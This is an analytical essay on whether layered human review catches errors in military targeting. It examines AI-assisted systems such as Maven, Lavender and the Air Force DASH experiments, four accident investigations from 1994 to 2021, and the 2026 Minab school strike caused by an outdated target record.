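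American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because staff may have prepared many of the targets weeks earlier and many reviewers can work at once.

In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, said the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. She described an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had picked them. Manson believes that people's ability to cross-check is eroding. However, her example is of one man at an early step, and it doesn't show how many of the targets he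 accepted were wrong or whether a later reviewer stopped them.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known report of a very short review concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system that, according to Trabucco and Larsen, helps identify combatants by analysing patterns of behaviour. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an account of its use in Gaza by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

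Checking that a target is male can catch some mistakes. Hamas's fighters are men, so a woman on the list suggests an error, perhaps because somebody passed on a phone. But the check can't detect when Lavender has identified the wrong man. According to the officers, the army knew from checking a sample that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong. If most of those mistakes pointed to men, a reviewer could perform the check perfectly and still approve most of them.

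The Israeli military disputes the account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports the same general position, that human analysts make the final decision and comply with the law of armed conflict.

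How long the analysts spent on each target and what else they opened matter more here than whether Lavender is "a database". Computer logs could show both, but the public has only the conflicting accounts of anonymous officers and the institution they served in. The officers agree on the general picture, which makes it somewhat more credible. But the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own habits and shouldn't be applied to every strike in the war.

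Another reported change was in policy rather than software. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a Washington Post investigation that found Israel had raised its limit on acceptable civilian deaths from one to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. Even a thorough reviewer would approve more deaths under the higher limit, so we can't judge from civilian casualties alone how well anyone checked the plans.

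### Early Maven in Somalia

The same difficulty affects a study of what happened in Somalia after Maven arrived, conducted by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that American special forces at Baledogle airbase began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives Airwars's counts as 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

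The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in the rate to 0.52. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties also rose, from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5, but the first period had so few strikes that this second rise could easily be chance.

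Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened this rule. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Because the software and the approval rules changed at almost the same time, the study can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

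*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) draws the suitably limited conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair answer to claims that it did, but it is not evidence that Maven caused the deaths. In 2017, Maven looked for objects in video and did not draft engagement plans, so the study is of little use for judging today's system.

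Shabibi also describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim.

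If Barakat is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. It is unclear from the published account what the commander knew when he made that judgement. Better detection gives reviewers more things to judge, often in a hurry, but not necessarily more information about each one.

### The case for specialist layers

Defenders of the present system can fairly reply that a plan can go wrong in many ways, and no single person is good at finding them all. The three specialists described earlier each catch 80% of errors in their own field and 10% elsewhere, while three generalists might each catch 40% of all errors. Together, the specialists catch 84% of the errors that fall within one of their fields, compared with 78% for the generalists, and the specialists should also loaf less.

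Layers of review help most when a later reviewer has information that the earlier ones lacked. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010. Gunmen opened fire from buildings in a town, and the rules allowed him to bomb them. As the final reviewer, he could see from his cockpit that the fire wasn't doing much damage and that his bombs would probably destroy neighbouring buildings, so he and his wingman held back. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. This safeguard would not have saved the flour merchant, because a pilot often can't tell who is inside a building.

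Slow review can also do harm. David Deptula, another retired Air Force general, recalled planners telling him in 2015 that a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve. He blames the restrictions of the time and worries about enemies who escaped. Delay can also endanger civilians, because evidence that was good on the first day may be wrong by the forty-fifth. Software that shortens the wait could remove some outdated records from the process if someone uses the saved time to look for new evidence.

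The older, larger staffs were not reliably right either. *Kill chain* recounts that Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of Iraqi leaders during the 2003 invasion, recommended fifty strikes, none of which killed its intended target. About 2,000 people worked on targeting in that war, but the size of the staff did not make up for bad intelligence about where the leaders were.

Human observers also miss a lot when they work without software. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes five people who watched drone video all day and still couldn't keep up, while early versions of Maven began to pick out people they had missed. Soldiers, in turn, can sometimes spot the software's faults. Probasco reports that some noticed its image recognition getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

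Supporters often cite her finding that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell, which had 2,000 people. The finding compares the efficiency of a team in an exercise with that of a cell in a war. It doesn't establish that the smaller team chose its targets more accurately.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

Better evidence on the quality of machine plans comes from DASH, a series of experiments the US Air Force began in 2025. Software companies had a week or two to build planning tools. Military staff then worked through simulated problems, such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base, and the Air Force compared the results with and without the software. It called each proposed solution a course of action, which is close to an engagement plan but covers a wider range of tasks.

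| Experiment | With software | Without software | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Three times as many valid solutions | Baseline | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Accuracy on par with people, but some machine plans would not work |
| DASH-3, 2025 | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
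| MASH, 2026 | Five or six tasks, by one officer's account | One task in the same time | No validity figures yet |

The DASH-1 results come from Breaking Defense, a trade publication. Its report on the next round, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), quotes a general who said the faulty plans contained subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A hurried reviewer is most likely to miss errors of this kind.

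According to the U.S. Department of War, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 would contain 1,800 invalid plans. Nobody would review all 6,000, so the software's ranking would determine which ones people saw.

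Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account of DASH-3, reports that the best tool produced valid plans 97% of the time and people 48%. If those rates carried over to real headquarters, 3% of plans from software with no review would be faulty, compared with about 5% from staff whose reviewers caught nine in ten faulty plans.

The result probably doesn't carry over neatly. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) lists several reasons, most of them from the colonel in charge. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under heavy time pressure. Some participants were junior, and everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar, unclassified data. The 97% figure is for the best of six companies' tools, and its developers had cleaned up the data and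 reworked the briefing documents for it. Comparing the best tool with people in general favours the software. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating options is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

The experiment also avoided part of the earlier problem, because the error the general had described in DASH-2 involved weather, which the experiment's simulation could not fully include. Staff added weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

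The meaning of "valid" matters more for the warehouse. The Air Force judged whether a plan was workable and tactically sound within a scenario written by its own organisers. A plan to destroy the depot with one bomb at 02:40 might well pass, because the bomb, aircraft and timing all fit the facts supplied. DASH therefore gives some reason to expect fewer of the errors a fires officer looks for, but almost none to expect fewer misidentified targets.

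The published results also leave out how many of the software's errors the participants caught. Better software can make each plan safer even if reviewers become much worse at catching errors. Suppose staff write 100 plans, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers miss a quarter of the errors, so 5 wrong plans go ahead. Software then writes 100 plans with only 5 wrong, and reviewers who have come to trust it miss 60% of the errors, so 3 go ahead. But CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what had been possible before Maven. With ten times as many plans at the same error rates, 30 wrong ones would go ahead.

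In May 2026 the Air Force began linking tools in a larger experiment called MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* explains that one tool identified objects, another matched them with available forces, and a third generated courses of action. A different team built each tool. Early results again showed faster decisions. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a later official account by Henley, says that well-designed software frees people's attention, but it gives no figures for speed or validity. The linked tools have the same weakness as the four reviewers, because the second and third tools work from whatever label the first one gives.

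## Four military accident investigations, 1994 to 2021

Accident investigations can sometimes show, almost minute by minute, how a wrong label gets past real reviewers and ends in an attack, because investigators have recordings and can question the people involved. Planning experiments such as DASH can't show this. In each of the four cases below, several people could have stopped an attack on the wrong target. Software classified the target in the Patriot case, but none of the four attacks came from a plan drafted by software.

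### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, reviews the Air Force's inquiry and draws on interviews with more than 160 people.

Either pilot could have stopped the attack, and so could several people aboard an AWACS, a radar plane that tracked aircraft and warned pilots about unknown ones. One controller handled aircraft flying to the zone, and another handled those inside it. A senior director supervised both controllers, a surveillance officer led the identification of unknown aircraft, and a mission crew commander was in charge of the whole crew. An airborne command officer on the plane also had the authority to call off an attack.

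The F-15 pilots didn't know any friendly helicopters were in the zone. The en-route controller did, because their crews had reported taking off for a place code-named Lima. He didn't look up where Lima was and thought the helicopters would stay near the edge of the zone, according to *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* by Leveson, Allen and Storey.

The pilots twice told the AWACS crew about unknown aircraft on their radar. The first time, the crew replied that it had nothing at that location. The second time, the en-route controller confirmed a radar return but didn't mention that it might be friendly. The helicopters' identification signals had begun to appear on the AWACS screens about seven minutes before the shootdown. They showed continuously for two minutes, until the fighters were too close to the helicopters for the crew to tell them apart. Four crew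 members had access to this information, but the president of the Air Force board, whose opinion GAO reprints, found no evidence that any of them noticed it.

Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once and looked at them for two to four seconds. The lead pilot took them for Hinds, a Russian-made type that Iraq used, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement. The wingman was the squadron commander and outranked the lead pilot, so fear of a superior can't explain why he didn't say he was unsure. A military judge who investigated the charges against him thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied, which would mean the reply played no part in the decision to attack.

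The command officer knew about the intercept but testified that he hadn't thought the pilots were committed to an attack, and that he was surprised by how quickly they acted. The rules required the pilots to report to him, but they had not. They were also under little time pressure. The mission director on the ground said they could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone.

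Nobody aboard the AWACS had taken charge of the helicopters. The surveillance crew told investigators that they were responsible only for the area south of the zone, while the other controllers said surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere. Air Force regulations supported the other controllers' account. Asked who was supposed to track the helicopters, the mission crew commander replied, "I cannot tell you that", according to Wikipedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

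When the helicopters' symbol separated from its track, the surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it. The senior director didn't respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. It was the crew's first day working together. They had done only one of the two required simulator sessions, and that session's list of friendly aircraft left out the Black Hawks. Experienced staff were aboard to help, but one was on a break in the galley and another was napping.

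Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, examined the crew's inaction in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). Its headings, as listed by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, include "Diffuse Responsibility: When Everyone's Responsible No One Is" and "The Fallacy of Social Redundancy". In his account, overlapping jobs meant as a backup let each person leave the helicopters to somebody else. He also describes "practical drift", in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. For example, en-route controllers had stopped handing helicopters to the controller inside the zone, probably because most helicopter trips barely crossed the boundary.

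Leveson and colleagues dispute Snook's claim that the handover was missed because a broken terminal interfered with communication between the two controllers. The en-route controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side.

The contradictory statements about who was responsible are good evidence for Snook's main point, but weaker than they look, because officers facing a possible court martial have an obvious reason to say that the helicopters were somebody else's job. The crew's behaviour before the shootdown is more convincing, since the surveillance officer had a doubt, passed it to a colleague and apparently did not pursue it.

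The Air Force board blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the lead pilot's mistake and the wingman's silence. The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, the senior director, who was acquitted. GAO found that the command officer had authority over such encounters, although the board had said he did not. He was therefore another safeguard that failed, but GAO thought it hard to say whether a direct call to him would have changed the outcome.

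### The Patriot missiles, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot is an air-defence system that was used in that war mainly to stop ballistic missiles. Its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results to the operators as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes.

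Each battery's crew could have stopped its engagement, and the battalion headquarters above it was the next check. The crews had very little independent information. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its battalion.

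The crews also had little reason to doubt the icon. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, traces their trust in the software to years of earlier decisions. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training didn't cover this and consisted largely of rote drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in both the battery and the battalion. Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

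The system's overall record helps to explain why this trust seemed reasonable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000. But American batteries carried out only 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even very rare misclassifications can account for a large share of engagements.

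The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the identification system, sharing more data between air-defence systems, and giving operators more control. It also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would give a crew a reason to doubt the icon independently of Patriot's own classification. The board acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation, so more human checking has a drawback. It judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

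These cases are good evidence of automation bias, particularly commission errors, but they contain almost no evidence about diffusion of responsibility. A second officer who relied on the same icon would probably have agreed with the first, however responsible each felt. The evidence on individual actions is also limited. The board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, and in his study Hawley deliberately left the operators' step-by-step actions to the official inquiries.

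### The hospital at Kunduz, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, counted 42 dead. Like the school in Minab in 2026, the hospital was a building that attackers are supposed to spare. The facts below come mainly from US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, and an earlier summary by General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan.

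The special forces commander who requested the attack could have stopped it. So could the controller who passed on his instructions, the gunship's crew, and the headquarters at Bagram airbase.

The ground commander wanted to hit a government building that insurgents had occupied, several hundred metres from the hospital. He couldn't see it and relied on a description from Afghan forces. The crew had the right coordinates, but they had moved away to evade what they thought was a missile, and from that distance their targeting system placed the coordinates in an open field. They looked for a large building nearby that fitted the description, and found the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the one they had chosen, even though they saw no hostile activity there.

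Headquarters had information that the crew lacked. MSF had given the American military the hospital's coordinates, most recently a few days before, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. The crew had taken off in a hurry without that list, and an equipment failure then prevented the aircraft from sending video or exchanging electronic messages. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed their target's coordinates to Bagram. Nobody there realised that they matched a hospital on the list.

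One minute is little time to look up a location, so the missed match doesn't show that staff at Bagram were careless or assumed somebody else had checked. The next delay is harder to excuse. MSF reached an officer at Bagram 12 minutes after the firing began, but headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand the mistake. The direct warning passed through several people before anyone connected it to the attack, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

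Central Command blamed human error, faulty procedures and equipment failures. It concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that the attack was not a war crime because they hadn't meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. MSF objected to the military investigating itself and called for an independent inquiry.

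### The drone strike in Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military expected another attack.

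The commander of the strike cell, the team running the operation, could have called off the strike, and the analysts and drone operators watching the video could have objected. They had intelligence that the attackers might use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, and they had followed Ahmadi's for about eight hours. They interpreted his stops and the things he loaded, which included containers of water, as preparations for a bombing.

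Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time, though people on his team found the image when they looked for it afterwards.

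Said found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence, and the Pentagon punished nobody. He recommended better sharing of information within the operation and new checks for civilians before a strike. He also noted that there had been no red team, a group assigned to challenge the main team's interpretation.

Having more people watch the same video might not have helped. Everyone had heard the same warning about a white Corolla, so each new viewer would probably have started with the same suspicion.

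### Which cases show diffusion of responsibility

Only one of the four cases offers reasonably good evidence of diffusion of responsibility in the strict sense, where people hold back because others could act.

| Case | Information that could have stopped the attack | Best-supported explanation | Evidence of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks | On the AWACS screens | Unclear duties, unclear radio calls and missing flight details | Fairly good |
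| Patriot | Mostly missing from the battery | Automation bias and unreliable identification | Almost none |
| Kunduz | On the no-strike list at headquarters | Failed communication and a very late check | Possible, but not shown |
| Kabul | Briefly visible on video | Confirmation bias and poor communication | Possible, but not shown |

Even the Black Hawk case is not a clear example of diffusion of responsibility, because some of the AWACS crew seem to have believed that tracking Army helicopters was not their job at all. In diffusion, people know they share a job and leave it to a colleague. Assigning the task to one named controller may address both problems.

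Most of the immediate changes after the 1994 shootdown gave crews more information rather than adding reviewers. The military put helicopter flight times in the daily flying orders, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. It also clarified the AWACS crew's duties. Because the military made these changes together, the absence of another such shootdown can't show which of them worked.

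### When a second crew member helps

Accident reports seldom describe mistakes that a colleague prevented. Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, looked for such cases in a European air force unit that flew Apache attack helicopters. Of the two pilots in each Apache, the one in front usually commanded the aircraft and operated the sensors and weapons, while the one behind flew. Bakx interviewed six pilots and five senior staff, watched training, and studied mission recordings, including one of a complete combat mission.

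The pilots often corrected each other. On the combat recording, a back-seater noticed his colleague's sensor wandering and immediately asked whether he was looking at the south side. The front-seater admitted that he had "dropped out for a moment" and had to find his bearings again. They had talked about how tired they were a few minutes earlier, so the back-seater may have been watching for a lapse.

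Having different tasks helped the pilots because it gave them different information. The front-seater looked at distant objects through a narrow sensor, while the back-seater watched the surrounding terrain. When one front-seater said he had lost the bigger picture, the back-seater could point out landmarks. Each pilot also depended on the other's work from moment to moment, so each had a reason to keep checking it. The F-15 pilots in 1994 had less to offer each other, since both had only a brief look at the same two helicopters.

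The arrangement could also fail in the way Snook describes. One Apache pilot warned that two people with separate tasks might both "just assume that the other one is doing his or her job". Another recalled an exercise in which several helicopters flew into a no-fly zone because somebody had drawn a line on the map for rough timings and the crews followed it as a route. Everyone involved in the planning could have objected, but they shared a faulty map, much as the reviewers of the warehouse plan share a faulty record.

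Experience and rank affected who spoke up. Pilots said that a suggestion from a section leader in the back seat carried more weight than the same suggestion from a beginner. When asked directly, most denied that authority was a problem, but the subject came up four times unprompted. Bakx suspects they were reluctant to admit to the problem because the unit prized assertiveness.

The thesis shows how a second person can help but not how often. Bakx studied one unit, concentrated on navigation, and didn't count the errors that crews caught or missed. A pilot drifting off course is also easier to catch than an analyst accepting an old database record, because a colleague can see the drift and correct it within seconds.

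### What accident reports can't show

Investigators choose cases because the safeguards failed, so the cases can't show how often the same safeguards work. Suppose four independent reviewers each catch 90% of wrong plans. One wrong plan in 10,000 gets past all of them, but an investigation of that one will find four people who missed the error. If each reviewer caught only 10%, about 6,600 of the 10,000 would get through, and an investigation of any one would find the same thing. The Black Hawk operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, which suggests that its safeguards had some value, though few of those hours may have tested them.

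The warnings look plainer in hindsight than they were at the time. An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 mistakes in the Black Hawk shootdown. Nobody has published a similar count for an ordinary day, when controllers may have skipped handovers and missed symbols just as often. Comparing the two counts would show which mistakes set 14 April apart from the days before it. Said's team also had the benefit of hindsight when it found the child in the Kabul video, because it already knew that children had died.

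Testimony also changes. On the day of the shootdown, the lead F-15 pilot said that one electronic check had given a friendly response. Nine days later he said the response had lasted only a second and attributed it to a system fault. The second account may be more precise, but by then he had good reason to play down a warning. The Pentagon also refused to let GAO interview the officers who had handled the disciplinary cases.

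Investigators can also start with part of their answer. The general who requested the Patriot study told the researchers at the outset that he was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley reached a very similar conclusion, which the test results and the Army's own inquiry support, but a team asked to study broken communication links might have ranked those first among the causes. Published accounts even disagree about simple facts. Leveson and colleagues say the AWACS senior director was tried for negligent homicide, while GAO gives the charge as dereliction of duty.

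The military doesn't discover all of its failures. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the Kabul attack a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted the mistake about two weeks later, after reporters traced Ahmadi's movements and interviewed his family and colleagues. A similar strike in a remote village might have stayed on record as a success.

Errors that reviewers catch are even less likely to become public. About a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, an airborne command officer heard F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft. He had worked out that it was outside the no-fly zone and suspected a trap, so he ordered them to stop. They ignored him several times before turning back, and some of them complained to him that evening. An order issued afterwards reminded pilots that the command officer had final authority, but the Air Force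 board never learned of it. GAO described the episode only because of the shootdown, which killed 26 people.

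## The Minab school strike of February 2026

Unlike the four older attacks, the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, was part of a campaign that used planning software. US Central Command used Maven to help build its target lists, though officials and reporters disagree about how much the software mattered.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, on land that had once belonged to the base. Teachers were asking parents by phone to collect their children because bombs had begun falling on Tehran.

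Reported death tolls differ. Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or under. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a total of 156, down from an earlier 168. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, writes that Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, although other reports give 168 as the total for children and adults together. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The two lowest counts are probably the most reliable because both rest on lists of names, though Airwars partly worked from the prosecutor's list.

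### An unpublished investigation

In March, a US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun (Michigan Public, 2026). A general from outside Central Command led the investigation. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April, and Cohen reports that Central Command then kept it. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

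The public therefore knows the findings only through officials' accounts, most of them anonymous. CNN and Bloomberg obtained many of the important accounts, which other outlets then repeated. Several articles that agree may therefore rely on the same few people.

A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. Human Rights Watch explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What was feasible at Minab depends partly on what commanders already knew about the age of their intelligence.

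### The outdated record

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times (2026) also found that watchtowers near the building had disappeared, that somebody had painted a sports field on the asphalt, and that the walls were now blue and pink. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, whose officers used it to create the coordinates for the strike.

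The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes the databases behind that label. The main one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, GAO, the congressional agency that reviewed the Black Hawk case, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

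One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

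The analyst's discovery doesn't count as a catch under the earlier definition, because the plan didn't change. A hypothetical example shows how much less effective reviews are when their discoveries don't reach the target database. Suppose each review has a 20% chance of noticing that a building has become a school, but only one discovery in ten reaches the database. Five independent reviews would then correct the record about 10% of the time. Doubling the number of reviews would raise that to 18%, while keeping five and getting every discovery into the database would raise it to 67%.

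The age of the pictures is less clear. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the military used seven-year-old imagery. But a picture from 2019 should have shown the playground and the separate entrances. If that report is right, reviewers may have looked at this evidence without recognising it, perhaps because they opened the picture only to confirm a location. CNN's sources describe intelligence about ten years old, so the two accounts may refer to different parts of the file.

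### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Three people told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, summarised CNN's reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Both MIDB and MARS showed that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. The Pentagon's leaders were pressing for targets, so staff first updated the "high-tier" ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft. These could move and posed the most direct threat to American forces. When the war began, many lower-tier entries were still out of date, including the one for the school.

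Giving the launchers priority makes sense, since old information about a mobile target is nearly useless. But a building's use can change even though its location doesn't, and the low priority of the Minab site was also a reason to postpone the attack until someone had checked it. Commanders may have wanted to hit the base immediately because the town is only about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, but the officials quoted so far haven't given that reason.

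If CNN's sources are right, the software issued a warning in the Minab case and people overrode it, whereas the software in the invented warehouse plan gave no warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform where staff developed targets, so they were not hidden in a separate archive.

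The accounts leave out how many targets carried the warning. If only a few did, ignoring it was reckless. If hundreds did, commanders still accepted a large risk, but the warning gave them little help in telling a school from a barracks with an old file. It is also unclear who could override the warning and whether that person had to record a reason.

The Pentagon did not answer these claims in detail. One US official told CNN that the investigation was taking longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

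### The last review

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources, mainly former military officials, who said the compound was probably a deliberate target, from a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures. The sources did not know whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

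That safeguard has the same gap as the nurses' voluntary double checks, because the comparison starts only after someone becomes suspicious. Running the comparison on every fixed target would not depend on suspicion, but someone would then have to examine many harmless changes, such as new roofs and parked lorries.

Albergotti argues that reviewers who saw no older pictures for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the target. This may be too generous to the reviewers, because a painted playground is visible in a single picture. However, military bases have sports fields too, and a reviewer who expects a base may not look for anything else.

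Commanders could also have requested vetting, the optional check by national intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether vetting took place. Vetting might have revealed the 2019 discovery if the request had reached the right analyst, but an agency that relied on the official database would only have confirmed the mistake.

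### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian deaths, but it had dismissed or reassigned most of them by the time of the strike. Erfan (2026) gives the most detailed figures in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. His newsletter, which is openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes them from a Bloomberg investigation. The number of these specialists across the department fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team fell from ten to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

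Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts also ended the office's work on updating the no-strike list. ProPublica reports that in 2025 Trump officials sidelined a wider plan for reducing civilian deaths when it was close to being put into practice.

A larger team could at least have looked at more targets. If checking one target for signs of civilian use takes an hour, ten people could check 1,000 targets in about two and a half working weeks, while one person would need about six months. The team might also have used sources that the other reviewers didn't, since its job was to look for civilians.

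But the old team might not have found this school. The label had been wrong since about 2016 and the analyst's note had gone unused since 2019, both before Congress called for the center in late 2022. Bryant himself said that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. The cuts removed a chance to catch an error that already existed.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

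According to Erfan's summary, the pace of the first day left staff with much less time to finalise each target than in earlier wars, and Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

The number of targets matters even if reviewers check each one just as carefully. Suppose one approved target in 500 is a civilian building. A day with 100 strikes would have about an 18% chance of hitting at least one such building. With 1,000 strikes, the chance is about 86%, and the expected number of civilian buildings hit is two.

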